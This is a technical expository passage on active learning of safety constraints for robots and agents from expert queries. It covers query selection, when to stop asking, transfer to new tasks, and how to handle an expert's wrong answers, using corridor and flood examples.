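In one extension, the user can allow the robot to open a door on the condition that it closes the door afterwards. The greedy method used both its questions on the same door, asking whether it was locked and whether it had to be closed again. MMRQ-k asked whether the door was locked and whether the carpet was locked. Permission to leave the door open is worth little, because closing it takes only one extra step.

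An approximate search for the query may lead to a less useful question, but it does not make the robot less safe, because the robot still changes only features known to be free. One weakness is the assumption that an answer about one feature reveals nothing about the others. A user who allows the robot to move one box may well allow it to move them all, and a robot that took this into account could ask fewer questions.

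### Searching for any safe plan

The 2018 method improves on a safe policy that the robot already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the robot starts without one. Standing still would be safe but would not complete the task. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy that reaches the goal or proves that none exists, while trying to keep the average number of questions low. The method needs a prior probability that each feature is free.

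In a simplified version of one example, a robot must open a door and then cross either carpet 2 or carpet 3. To prove that the task is impossible, the robot must find a locked feature on every route. It can do this with one answer about the door or two about the carpets.

To prove that the task is possible, it uses irreducible infeasible sets, an idea from linear programming. A set of unknown features is an irreducible infeasible set if it meets two conditions:

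- If all the features in the set are locked and all the other unknown features are free, no safe policy exists.
- If any one feature in the set becomes free, a safe policy exists.

Here there are two such sets, one containing only the door and the other containing both carpets. A safe policy exists once the user has declared at least one feature in each set free.

The robot doesn't know in advance which of the two proofs it will be able to complete, so it scores each feature by the progress it would make toward both:

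score = *P*(free) × share of remaining infeasible sets that contain the feature + *P*(locked) × share of remaining routes that contain it.

Suppose the door has a 50% chance of being free and each carpet has a 60% chance. The door's score is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and each carpet's is 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. The robot therefore asks about the door first and needs 1.7 questions on average, the fewest possible. A robot that picked the route most likely to be safe and asked about its most promising feature would start with a carpet and need 2.24 questions on average. A rug on neither route scores zero, even though asking about it could yield a full bit of information.

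This score can lead the robot to choose a poor first question when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the door has a 90% chance of being free and each carpet has a 10% chance, the door still has the higher score, but starting with it takes 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the carpets takes 2.09, because both are probably locked, and confirming that proves the task is impossible.

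Zhang and colleagues' second scoring rule handles this case correctly. For each possible answer, it estimates how many more questions each proof would take. It does this by dividing the number of sets or routes still to cover by the most that one question can cover on average. It then weights the two estimates by the probabilities that a safe policy does or does not exist. Each proof on its own has the diminishing returns that make greedy questioning reliable, but neither combined score has a performance guarantee.

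The paper also gives a shortcut that can fail, which identifies the irreducible infeasible sets as those that share exactly one feature with every route. Suppose three routes change features 1 and 2, features 2 and 3, and features 1 and 3. Locking any two features blocks all three routes, so each pair is an irreducible infeasible set, but each pair shares two features with one of the routes. A program that used the shortcut would find no sets and report, before asking any questions, that it already had a safe policy. The program should use the original definition, or at least check that it can produce such a policy.

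In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues generated 200 layouts for each setting, all 6×6 grids with five walls and 10 to 14 carpets. Both scoring rules needed nearly as few questions as the best possible plan, which took about 41 seconds per question to compute with 14 carpets. The second rule did slightly better than the first but took slightly longer. Simpler rules worked well only when most carpets were likely to be free or most were likely to be locked. The second rule also came closest to the ideal on a 10×10 grid with 40 carpets, where the program had only five seconds to look for routes and infeasible sets.

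### Finding the best allowed option

The agent often needs to find the best allowed plan, not just any allowed one. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem with a fixed list of options. A car manufacturer, for example, might have a set of ready-made driving programs. It can calculate the travel time of each, but needs people to judge whether they feel safe and comfortable. The manufacturer tests the programs in a simulator, so the agent may try forbidden ones while learning, as long as its final choice is allowed.

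Each option is a list of *d* feature values, *x*. The reward is a known weighted sum of these values. The constraint allows an option if a second weighted sum, φ·*x*, is zero or less, but the weights φ are unknown. Each query returns φ·*x* for one option, plus random noise.

Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), works in rounds:

1. Calculate a confidence interval for each option's constraint value.
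2. Mark an option as forbidden if its whole interval is above zero, and as allowed if no part of it is.
3. Discard every option with less reward than the best one marked as allowed.
4. If any options are still unresolved, choose queries that will shrink their intervals as much as possible, and start another round. Otherwise, return the best allowed option.

A hypothetical case with four driving programs shows the effect of the third step.

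| Program | Reward | Interval for the constraint value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Forbidden |
| 2 | 8 | −0.2 to 0.3 | Unresolved |
| 3 | 6 | −0.6 to −0.1 | Allowed |
| 4 | 3 | −0.4 to 0.4 | Discarded |

An agent that asked about the option with the widest interval would ask about program 4. ACOL skips program 4 because program 3 is allowed and has a higher reward. Only program 2 could still change the choice.

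The number of queries depends mainly on how close the options are to the limit. If *C* is the distance between the limit and the closest option, ACOL needs at most about

*d* / *C*²

queries, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With ten features and a distance of 0.05, this is 4,000, and halving the distance raises it to 16,000. Lindner and colleagues prove that some problems are this hard for any method. ACOL's full bound is often much lower, because it counts only the options that are still unresolved in each round.

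In one artificial test, adding features that had no bearing on the choice did not increase the number of queries ACOL needed, whereas methods that tried to learn about every option equally needed more and more. ACOL performed nearly as well as an ideal method that used the true constraint to choose its queries.

ACOL was less practical in the driving simulation. The constraint combined rules such as staying on the road, keeping to the speed limit and not getting too close to other cars, and a simulated expert gave yes-or-no answers. ACOL needed fewer answers than the other methods with guarantees, but still about 100,000, which would take a person 139 hours at five seconds each. Using narrower confidence intervals, set by trial and error instead of theory, reduced this to about 1,000 answers, or 1.4 hours. The program still found the right option every time if the intervals were not too narrow,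 but it was no longer guaranteed to do so.

Lindner and colleagues also tested a method that obeys the constraint while learning, by trying only options it has already proved are allowed. In a simple problem with ten options, this method needed many more queries than a greedy version of ACOL. In their other test problems it got stuck, because it could not learn enough about the remaining options from the ones it could safely try.

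In *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022) also look for the best safe option. Their method can rule out an option by showing either that it is unsafe or that another is better, and it compares how hard each is to show.

### When to stop

An agent that only needs a plan can stop asking questions before it has resolved every disputed state, which it would have to do to identify the whole constraint. When it should stop depends on what the user wants from the plan.

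If any safe plan will do, the agent can stop asking questions when its chosen plan contains no disputed state. To find the best plan, it must also keep asking until every plan with more reward contains a state known to be forbidden. ACOL uses the second rule. It can also return the best option proved allowed so far, which is useful if the expert has to leave early. Both rules can fail if the true constraint is not among the agent's hypotheses.

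Another rule is to stop asking when the expert's time is worth more than the expected gain from asking. If the tool trip is worth 8 points and has a 5 in 8 chance of being allowed, knowing the constraint for certain would be worth 5 points on average, so the agent should never plan to use more than 5 points' worth of the expert's time.

Judging each question separately can make the agent stop asking too early. Suppose the hazard is a single hole and each question deducts 1.5 points. Asking only about cell 1 has no immediate value, because even if it is allowed, cells 2 and 3 are still in dispute. Asking about cell 5 is worth 1 point, because there is a 1 in 8 chance that the hole is there, which would make the trip safe. No single question is worth 1.5 points, so an agent that looks one step ahead asks nothing. If it instead checks cells 1, 2 and 3 in turn, it gains 5 points on average and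 loses an average of 2.625 × 1.5 = 3.94 points to questions, for a net gain of about 1.06.

A third rule, from *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, uses a confidence target. The user specifies a confidence level and a minimum reward. The program learns a constraint that should, with that confidence, be at least as strict as the true one, then finds the best policy that obeys it. If the policy's reward is below the minimum, the program prompts the expert for more demonstrations, which let it relax the constraint at the same confidence level. It stops when the policy reaches the minimum reward.

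The paper tests this on a simulated walking robot with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations and a confidence level of 80%. In all three cases, the rate of violations eventually fell below 20%, and the reward increased with the number of demonstrations. At 70% confidence, violations should have fallen below 30%, but they did so in only four of the five simulated robots, the exception being a pendulum. The rule also can't detect when the true constraint makes the minimum reward impossible. More demonstrations won't help in that case, so the designer should set a limit on how many to collect.

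The program asks for more demonstrations without choosing what they should show. A designer could combine its stopping rule with a method such as GP-ACL, which requests demonstrations in uncertain places.

### The next task

The main objection to asking only what changes the current plan is that the robot will have to ask again when a new plan depends on something it hasn't learned. For example, after the robot fetches a tool from cell 3, the owner may want something from cell 6. If the robot knows only that cell 3 is allowed, it has to ask about cell 6.

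Whether this matters depends on how many tasks there will be. Locating the flood takes three questions, after which the robot can plan any trip in the corridor. Deciding about the first tool takes only one question. But if the owner asks for something from cell 1, then cell 2, and so on up to cell 7, a robot that asks only about the current trip needs 4.375 questions on average and has to interrupt the owner repeatedly instead of asking everything in one sitting.

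Lindner and colleagues argue that constraints transfer well to new tasks. They compared constraints with penalties in three driving scenarios. The car had to keep to a target speed in the first and pull over to the right in the second, and other vehicles blocked the road in the third. The best penalty size differed in each scenario, but the same constraint worked in all three.

This supports representing safety rules as constraints, but it isn't evidence that a partly learned constraint will transfer, because the test used the true constraint rather than one that ACOL had learned. In the example with four driving programs, ACOL stops without finding out whether program 4 is allowed. If program 4 is the fastest in the next task, the agent will need more answers before it can use that program.

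In Zhang and colleagues' setting, the robot can reuse the user's earlier answers in the next task if the user's wishes don't depend on the task. For example, a carpet that the user has declared free remains free. The robot still has to work out again which features are relevant, because a door that was irrelevant to reaching the switch may be the only way to the next goal.

SABRE ignores the task's reward while it asks questions, so the answers it gets also prepare the agent for other tasks in the same environment. Ignoring the reward takes more exploration than a single task may need. A designer who knows roughly which tasks are coming could instead score each question by its average value across those tasks.

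The agent must also remember which states it has not asked about. If it saves only its best guess at the constraint after the first task, it can no longer tell states the expert allowed from states that were irrelevant to that task, and it could treat an unchecked state as safe on the next one. Keeping the version space, or the confidence intervals in ACOL's case, prevents this because unchecked states stay unresolved, and the agent can ask about them when a new plan needs them.

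## What happens when the expert answers wrongly

Most of the methods described so far treat every answer as true. If an agent deletes each constraint hypothesis that an answer contradicts, a single wrong answer deletes the true constraint, and no later answer can bring it back. The agent may then end up certain of a wrong hypothesis that marks a forbidden cell as safe.

### One mistake in the corridor

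Suppose the corridor has a single hole (Family A), in cell 2. The agent points to stretches of the corridor on a map and asks whether they are safe. The expert overlooks the hole the first time, then answers correctly.

| Question | Truth | Expert's answer | Cells still suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cells 1 to 4 all allowed? | No | Yes | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Are cells 5 and 6 both allowed? | Yes | Yes | 7, 8 |
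| Is cell 7 allowed? | Yes | Yes | 8 |

The agent concludes that the hole is in cell 8. This is a false-forbidden error on cell 8 and a false-safe error on cell 2. When the owner asks for the tool in cell 3, the only remaining hypothesis allows the trip, and the robot drives into the hole in cell 2. The agent had no warning, because all three answers fit that hypothesis.

The wording of the questions affects which cell the agent identifies as unsafe. If the second question had been about the whole path from the start to cell 6, the expert would have truthfully called it unsafe because of cell 2. The agent had already cleared cells 1 to 4, so it would have concluded that the unsafe cell was 5 or 6. After hearing that the path to cell 5 was also unsafe, it would have settled on cell 5 and still marked cell 2 as safe.

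In a flooded corridor (Family B), a wrong answer shifts the agent's estimate of the water's edge. If the flood starts at cell 2 and the expert wrongly allows cell 4, the agent can place the edge no earlier than cell 5, even if all later answers are truthful. Cells 2, 3 and 4 are then false-safe. If the flood starts at cell 7 and the expert wrongly forbids cell 4, the agent places the edge at cell 4, and cells 4, 5 and 6 are false-forbidden.

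A wrong "forbidden" answer can lead to a violation when the designer has assumed that there is only one hazard. For example, if the expert tells the Family A agent that cell 5 is forbidden when the hole is in cell 2, the agent deletes every other hypothesis and marks cell 2 as safe.

In a flood, wrong answers to early questions do the most damage. Suppose a corridor has 1,000 cells and the water starts at cell 2. If the expert wrongly answers "allowed" for cell 500, 499 flooded cells are marked as safe. A wrong answer to the last question moves the estimated edge of the water by only one cell, but that is still enough to put the robot in the water.

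### How long the true constraint survives

The true constraint predicts every truthful answer, so it survives until the first wrong answer about a disputed state. If the expert errs independently on each question with probability *e*, the chance that the truth survives *n* answers is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

| Answers | *e* = 1% | *e* = 5% | *e* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 73% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
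| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 0.003% |

If an expert is right 95% of the time, the agent has probably deleted the true constraint after 20 answers. A well-chosen hypothesis class and good query selection reduce this risk by requiring fewer questions, but they don't remove it. At the same error rate, the ten questions that locate a flood among 1,000 cells still leave a 40% chance of deleting the true constraint.

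### Why the agent does not notice

If the remaining hypotheses disagree about whether a state is safe, at least one of them will fit whichever answer the expert gives, so the answer can never empty an exact version space. An agent that asks only about such states will never encounter a contradiction, however many answers are wrong.

The agent can expose an error only by asking about something it considers settled. In the single-hole example, it needs just one more question, "Is cell 8 forbidden?" The expert truthfully says no, which leaves the version space empty and shows that something has gone wrong.

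This check works well in Family A because any earlier mistake leaves the agent with the wrong suspect. With three questions and *e* = 5%, the agent picks the wrong cell 14.3% of the time. The check misses the mistake only if the expert errs again, so the chance of an unnoticed mistake falls to 0.7%. The check takes one extra question, and in another 4.3% of cases the agent picks the right cell but the check raises a false alarm.

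In a flood, an agent whose main goal is to avoid violations should check cells it has marked as allowed, starting near the flood's supposed edge. For example, if the agent has wrongly marked cells 1 to 4 as dry and cell 5 as the first wet one, checking cell 5 won't reveal the error, because that cell really is forbidden, but checking cell 3 will. The random audits described earlier serve the same purpose when nothing indicates where a mistake is likely to be.

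A contradiction does not show which answer is wrong. In the single-hole example, any cell could be the hole if exactly one of the four answers was wrong. A mistake in the first answer would put the hole in cells 1 to 4, a mistake in the second would put it in cell 5 or 6, and so on. The designer could start again, but that would throw away three correct answers.

### Why active questions attract errors

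Agents that look for disagreement ask about the states where experts are least reliable. *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) describes most active strategies as "noise seeking", because the most informative examples are typically also the most prone to error. For example, an agent that already knows about dry floors and deep water will ask about a damp patch, which is also harder for the expert to judge.

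For example, suppose the expert errs on 1% of cells in general but on 30% of those within seven cells of the water's edge. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, the expert would answer randomly chosen questions wrongly about 1.4% of the time. When the agent searches by halving, at least the last three of its ten questions fall within seven cells of the edge, and the chance that all ten answers are right drops from 90% to about 32%. Most of these mistakes come late and move the estimated edge by only a few cells, but those are the cells where the robot needs to know whether it can take another step.

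Questions that the agent composes itself bring a further risk of wrong answers. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, study how much an agent gains if it can ask about any point instead of choosing from a supply of real ones. For a straight boundary in two dimensions, the number of questions falls from roughly 1/ε to ln(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. They assume that every answer is right and leave noise to future work. They also acknowledge that composed questions may be unnatural or hard to interpret, which gives the expert more opportunities to err.

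Once the agent considers a state settled, it stops collecting evidence about it. The algorithm CAL asks about every disputed state it draws and skips settled ones. The algorithm by Huang, Agarwal, Langford and Schapire decides whether to ask about each state as it arrives and never revisits the decision. For settled states, it fills in the answer that its current best hypothesis predicts. This is harmless as long as the agent hasn't ruled out the best hypothesis in the class, because the filled-in answers then match that hypothesis's predictions. If the agent had already ruled it out, it would treat the filled-in answers as further evidence for its mistake.

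The experiments in the earlier sections give little guidance on a realistic value for *e*, because programs usually played the expert. Contractors did make mistakes while exploring the 3D arenas, but those were steering errors, and the studies don't show how often people wrongly call a state safe.

A designer can estimate an expert's miss rate by mixing in questions with known answers. If the expert misses 5 out of 100 known hazards, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. This estimate is still imprecise. The chance that the true constraint survives 20 such questions is 72% at the lower end of the interval and 9% at the upper end.

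### Different kinds of mistake

Which remedy works depends on how the errors arise. Researchers use several models:

- **Independent errors:** each answer is wrong with some probability below one half, and asking again gives a fresh chance of a correct answer. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, makes this assumption.
- **Consistent errors:** the expert gives the same wrong answer every time, perhaps because of a misunderstanding about the rule. This matches the setting of Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, where a fixed function supplies the answers but need not match any hypothesis.
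- **Near coin flips:** in some states the expert says "allowed" about half the time, so even many answers barely favor either side.
- **Arbitrary errors:** the designer assumes nothing about the cause. Balcan and colleagues include mismatched hypotheses, real randomness and deliberate sabotage.

### Lowering weights instead of deleting hypotheses

A Bayesian agent that expects mistakes keeps all its hypotheses and adjusts their probabilities after each answer. If it assumes an error rate of 10%, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis that fits the answer by 0.9 and the probability of each one that doesn't by 0.1, then rescales them to add up to 1.

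In the single-hole example, the eight hypotheses start at 12.5% each. After the same three answers, the hypothesis for cell 8 has contradicted none of them, and every other hypothesis has contradicted exactly one. The weight for cell 8 is 0.9³ = 0.729, and each of the others has 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081. Cell 8 therefore has a probability of

0.729 / (0.729 + 7 × 0.081) = 0.5625,

and each other cell has 0.0625. The agent favors the wrong cell but has not ruled out the right one.

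The agent now asks about cell 8, and the expert correctly says it is allowed. Every hypothesis has now contradicted one answer, so all eight return to 12.5%, and the one wrong answer has cancelled the three correct ones. After four questions the agent is as uncertain as it was at the start, and its probabilities reflect that, whereas the agent that deleted hypotheses was certain of something false after three.

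The best next question could be the first one again, about cells 1 to 4, because it splits the probability evenly. If the expert now truthfully says that the stretch is unsafe, those four cells have a combined probability of 90%.

Dasgupta and Tosh build the same idea into query by committee. Each time an answer contradicts a hypothesis, the program multiplies that hypothesis's weight by exp(−β), so a larger β penalizes contradictions more heavily. If the expert is assumed to answer wrongly 10% of the time, β is about 2.2. An infinite β eliminates a hypothesis after a single contradiction. Dasgupta and Tosh prove that with a finite β the method still converges on the target under suitable conditions.

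The method depends on the assumed error rate. After the three answers in the table, an agent that assumes 1% gives cell 8 a probability of 93% and puts the chance of meeting the hole on the way to cell 3 at 2.8%. An agent that assumes 10% puts that chance at 18.75%. Both would return to equal probabilities after a truthful check, but the agent that assumes 1% is more likely to set off without checking.

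### Asking the same question again

The simplest remedy for independent errors is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. If the expert errs 10% of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong 0.9% of the time. Asking each of the three corridor questions five times therefore gives a 97% chance of finding the hole, compared with 73% for asking each once.

Nowak proves a general guarantee. If error-free halving needs *n*₀ questions, *R* repeats of each will identify the right hypothesis with a probability of at least

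1 − *n*₀ × exp(−*R* × (½ − α)²),

where α is the expert's highest error rate on any question. The formula requires 26 repeats for 95% confidence in the eight-cell corridor at an error rate of 10%, many more than the five that are really enough. It also shows how the cost rises as answers approach coin flips. At an error rate of 40%, the same guarantee requires 410 repeats.

Repeating a question is useless if the expert errs consistently. An expert who has forgotten about the hole in cell 2 will call cells 1 to 4 safe each time. Worse, an agent that treats three such answers as independent evidence will put the chance of a hole there at only 0.14%.

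Agreement between repeated answers therefore can't prove that the expert is reliable. If errors are independent at a rate of 10%, two answers to the same yes-or-no question will differ 18% of the time, and the agent can estimate the error rate from how often they differ. Consistent errors produce no differences, so to catch them the agent should ask a second expert who does not share the misunderstanding, or ask a different question about the same cell. An expert who overlooked the hole in a long stretch may notice it when the agent asks about cell 2 alone.

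### Tolerating one mistake

The agent can do better than repeating every question if it knows a limit on how many of the expert's answers can be wrong. Balcan and colleagues mention a classic example, Ulam's problem, in which a questioner must find a hidden item when some answers may be false.

With at most one false answer among *q*, each hypothesis can produce *q* + 1 different sequences: one with every answer right, and one for each place where the error could occur. To tell *N* hypotheses apart, the agent therefore needs

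*N* × (*q* + 1) ≤ 2^*q*.

For eight cells, this means at least six questions, compared with three if the expert is always right. Six are enough if the agent may ask about any group of cells. It can number the cells from 000 to 111 in binary, ask for each of the three digits, and then ask whether each pair of digits matches. If one of the six answers is false, the agent can still identify the cell. For 1,000 cells, the minimum rises from 10 questions to 14.

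At an error rate of 5%, the chance of at most one mistake in six answers is 96.7%. Asking each of the original three questions three times would give 97.8% but take nine questions. However, the six-question plan involves asking about scattered groups, such as cells 1, 3, 5 and 7, which an expert may find harder to judge than a continuous stretch.

### Searching with noisy answers

Another approach lets the search revisit doubtful answers automatically. The agent asks about the middle of its current probability distribution, updates the distribution after the answer, and repeats. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces this rule to Horstein, who used it to send a number over an unreliable channel. It also cites a proof that the rule minimizes the entropy of the posterior.

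The flooded corridor example shows how the agent recovers from a wrong answer. The water starts at cell 2, the expert wrongly allows cell 4, and the agent assumes that 10% of the expert's answers are wrong.

| Question | Answer | Chance that the flood starts by cell 4 | Most probable start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 | Allowed (wrong) | 10% | Cells 5 to 8, equally |
| Cell 6 | Forbidden | 17% | Cells 5 and 6, equally |
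| Cell 5 | Forbidden | 28% | Cell 5 |
| Cell 4 again | Forbidden | 78% | Cells 1 to 5, equally |

The agent asked about cell 4 again, without being told to check the first answer, because that cell's posterior probability of being forbidden was by then the closest to one half. With hard elimination, the agent would have stopped after three questions and placed the edge at cell 5.

Nowak extends the approach to other hypothesis classes. Under conditions that guarantee nearly even splits, his algorithm identifies the right hypothesis with a number of questions proportional to log *N*, even with noise. His bound for the method of repeating questions has an extra logarithmic factor, which he conjectures is unavoidable.

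When the expert's error rate is 10%, each answer gives at most 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, so an agent that wants to be nearly certain where a flood is among 1,000 cells needs at least about 19 answers on average. Asking each of the ten halving questions seven times takes 70 answers for 97% confidence. A search that repeats only the questions whose answers are in doubt could need far fewer.

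All these methods assume errors are independent. A consistent error on cell 4 would mislead the adaptive search each time it returned there.

### When nothing is known about the errors

Agnostic active learning does without a model of the errors. It also does not assume that any hypothesis fits every answer. Its aim is a hypothesis that disagrees with the expert at most ε more often than the best one in the class. Balcan and colleagues published the first algorithm with such a guarantee for arbitrary noise, called A². Applied to constraints, it works as follows:

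1. Draw random states from the region of disagreement and ask the expert about them.
2. For each hypothesis, calculate an upper and a lower limit on how often it disagrees with the expert in that region.
3. Delete a hypothesis only if its lower limit is above the smallest upper limit of any hypothesis.
4. When the region has shrunk by half, start a new round with fresh questions.
5. Stop when the remaining uncertainty, multiplied by the size of the region, is at most ε.

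Suppose the flood in a 1,000-cell corridor starts at cell 301 and the expert errs independently on 5% of cells. The true hypothesis disagrees with about 5% of the answers. A hypothesis that puts the edge at cell 501 mislabels 20% of the cells and disagrees with about 23% of the answers. After 100 answers, the rough 95% intervals are 1% to 9% for the true hypothesis and 15% to 31% for the false one, so the agent can delete the false one. (A² uses wider intervals that hold for all hypotheses at once.) A hypothesis with the edge at cell 311 disagrees with about 5.9% of the answers, so the agent will need more answers to delete it.

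Let η be the share of states on which the best hypothesis disagrees with the expert. Balcan and colleagues prove that for thresholds such as the flood, A² keeps the exponential advantage of halving if η is below ε/16. When η is larger than ε, the number of answers grows roughly as

η² / ε².

This matches a lower bound by Kääriäinen, so no algorithm can do much better against arbitrary noise. With η at 5%, the expression is 25 for an ε of 1% and 2,500 for an ε of 0.1%. These figures omit constant factors, but each extra digit of accuracy still multiplies the number of questions by 100. Without noise, an extra digit would add only a few questions.

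The expert's errors may be concentrated in one place. Suppose the expert answers almost at random about a tenth of the map, which makes η about 5%. If the answers there favor "allowed" by 55% to 45%, we need about 270 of them to have a 95% chance of detecting the majority. If the split is 50.5% to 49.5%, we need about 27,000. Nowak's faster rate does not contradict this, because he assumes that the probability of a correct answer always exceeds one half by at least a fixed amount.

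### Refusing to decide

One way around the lower bound is to leave a state undecided when the expert is equally likely to give either answer. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains why agents get stuck on these states. An "uncertainty-based" learner keeps requesting labels until it can tell which answer is more likely. In these states it never can, even though either choice would match the expert equally well.

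*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) lets the classifier abstain and guarantees that it does so only where the true probability of each label is close to one half. The classifier then needs exponentially fewer labels than learners that must always decide. This does not contradict the bound of Balcan and colleagues, because the guarantee counts abstentions differently from ordinary errors.

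For a safety constraint, abstaining means that the agent treats the damp patch as forbidden and stops asking about it. This may produce false-forbidden errors, but it is sensible if the patch is small and no important route crosses it.

### Newer bounds

Until recently, general guarantees for agnostic active learning included a factor such as the disagreement coefficient, which can be very large, so they established an advantage over random questions only for some hypothesis classes. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes that factor from the leading term of the bound. For every hypothesis class, this term is now smaller than for passive learning by a factor proportional to η, the best hypothesis's error rate, so halving η roughly doubles the advantage. The result applies only to the leading term.

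Other recent results rely on a particular kind of constraint or expert. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) considers linear rules when the states follow a bell-shaped distribution. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its algorithm needs about

min(1/*p*, 1/ε) + *d*

answers, where *p* is the share of states in the rarer class and *d* is the number of features. If 1% of states are forbidden, the first term is about 100 for any ε below 1%. Without noise, an agent could find examples of the rare class quickly by asking about extreme states. With arbitrary noise, the paper argues, it can't avoid the first term. The algorithm also guarantees only an error within a constant factor of the best possible, which may be too weak for a dangerous hazard.

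*Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) gives an algorithm for an expert whose chance of saying "forbidden" rises smoothly with a weighted sum of features. The number of labels it uses is at most a polynomial function of the fewest any algorithm would need on the same problem, times *d*² and logarithmic factors, where *d* is the number of features. However, the theorem allows an error of up to 17 times the target and guarantees success with only 70% probability.

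A separate theory covers consistent errors. Ben-David and colleagues measure a hypothesis class by its diameter *K*, the largest number of states on which two hypotheses differ. For random questions and finite *K*, earlier work had reduced the number of answers needed from about 1/ε² to about *K*/ε. They reduce it further, to about *K*^(1/3)/ε. Their method picks the hypothesis that best fits the answers, then overrides it with the expert's answer wherever the expert has given one.

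Choosing which questions to ask could help more. With only two hypotheses, the agent can ask once about each of the *K* states where they differ. For *K* = 1,000, an ε of 1% and 95% confidence, the bound for random questions is about 28,400 answers, compared with 1,000 for this approach. Ben-David and colleagues leave larger classes to future work.

The agnostic guarantees measure agreement with the expert. Memorizing the expert's answers corrects the constraint if the expert is right and the hypotheses are too simple, but it preserves a false-safe error if the expert is consistently wrong about cell 2. Agreement with the expert implies agreement with the truth only under further assumptions. For example, if the expert errs independently with probability *e* on every state, an excess disagreement of ε corresponds to a true error of ε/(1 − 2*e*), or 1.25% when ε is 1% and *e* is 10%.

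### Demanding more evidence for "safe"

None of these bounds distinguishes between the two kinds of error, but a false-safe error usually costs far more than a false-forbidden one. The agent can allow for this when it acts. If entering a state gains *b* points when it is allowed and loses *L* points when it is forbidden, entering is worthwhile only if the probability that it is forbidden is below

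*b* / (*b* + *L*).

The tool trip is worth 8 points. If the penalty for falling into the hole is 152 points, the robot should go only if the risk of falling is below 5%. If the penalty is 792 points, the limit is 1%. A designer who considers any violation unacceptable can't calculate the limit this way and has to choose a maximum risk directly.

A low limit requires several answers that agree. The next table shows how many more "allowed" than "forbidden" answers the agent needs about a state that initially has a 50% chance of being forbidden, assuming the expert's errors are independent.

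| Maximum risk | *e* = 2% | *e* = 10% | *e* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1% | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 4 | 9 |

In contrast, a single answer of "forbidden" is enough reason for the agent to stay out of a state, at least until it has a reason to ask again. The agent can save the expert's time by asking for the extra answers only about states on a route it wants to take.

This rule would have prevented the accident in the single-hole example. An agent that assumes a 10% error rate calculates the risk of the tool trip as 18.75% after three answers, above the 5% limit, so it stays out or asks more questions. But the agent that assumes a 1% error rate calculates a risk of 2.8% and drives into the hole, so a strict limit gives little protection if the designer overestimates the expert's accuracy.

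The expert may also make one kind of error more often than the other. Suppose someone overlooks 20% of hazards but raises a false alarm on only 2% of safe states. If a state initially has a 50% chance of being forbidden, the answer "allowed" lowers that chance only to 17%, while "forbidden" raises it to 98%. An agent that used the average error rate of 11% for both answers would trust "allowed" too much, so the designer should estimate the two rates separately.

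### What SABRE's guarantee loses

SABRE is guaranteed never to take an unsafe action only if the expert is always right, and Bennett and colleagues do not model wrong answers. If a wrong answer eliminates the true constraint from the hypotheses, the policies that the remaining hypotheses allow may be unsafe.

At an error rate of 1%, the true constraint has only a 49% chance of remaining among the hypotheses after 70 answers, about the number SABRE had used when its average return reached 1.9 in the experiment. At 5%, the chance is below 3%. Losing the true constraint does not always cause a violation, because the remaining hypotheses may still forbid every dangerous action the agent would otherwise take. But safety is no longer guaranteed, and the theorem does not provide a weaker, probabilistic guarantee instead.

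SABRE also acts on the expert's wrong answers. Suppose the corridor is flooded from cell 5 onward, and in the fifth epoch the expert wrongly allows the move from cell 4 to cell 5. In the sixth epoch, SABRE treats entering cell 5 as safe and heads there to resolve its hypotheses' disagreement about the next move. The robot drives into the water, photographs cell 5, and asks whether it may continue to cell 6. Even if the expert correctly says no, SABRE still considers cell 5 safe and may enter it again in every later episode. It won't ask about the earlier move again, because its hypotheses no longer disagree about it.

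A designer could make SABRE more tolerant of wrong answers by keeping every hypothesis that contradicts no more than a set number of answers, and permitting only the policies that all of them allow. With a limit of one, SABRE would keep the true constraint despite any single mistake. If the expert answered wrongly 1% of the time, the true constraint would have an 84% chance of being kept after 70 answers, and a limit of three would raise this to 99.5%. The agent would need more answers before it could enter new places, and the guarantee would depend on a correct estimate of the expert's error rate.
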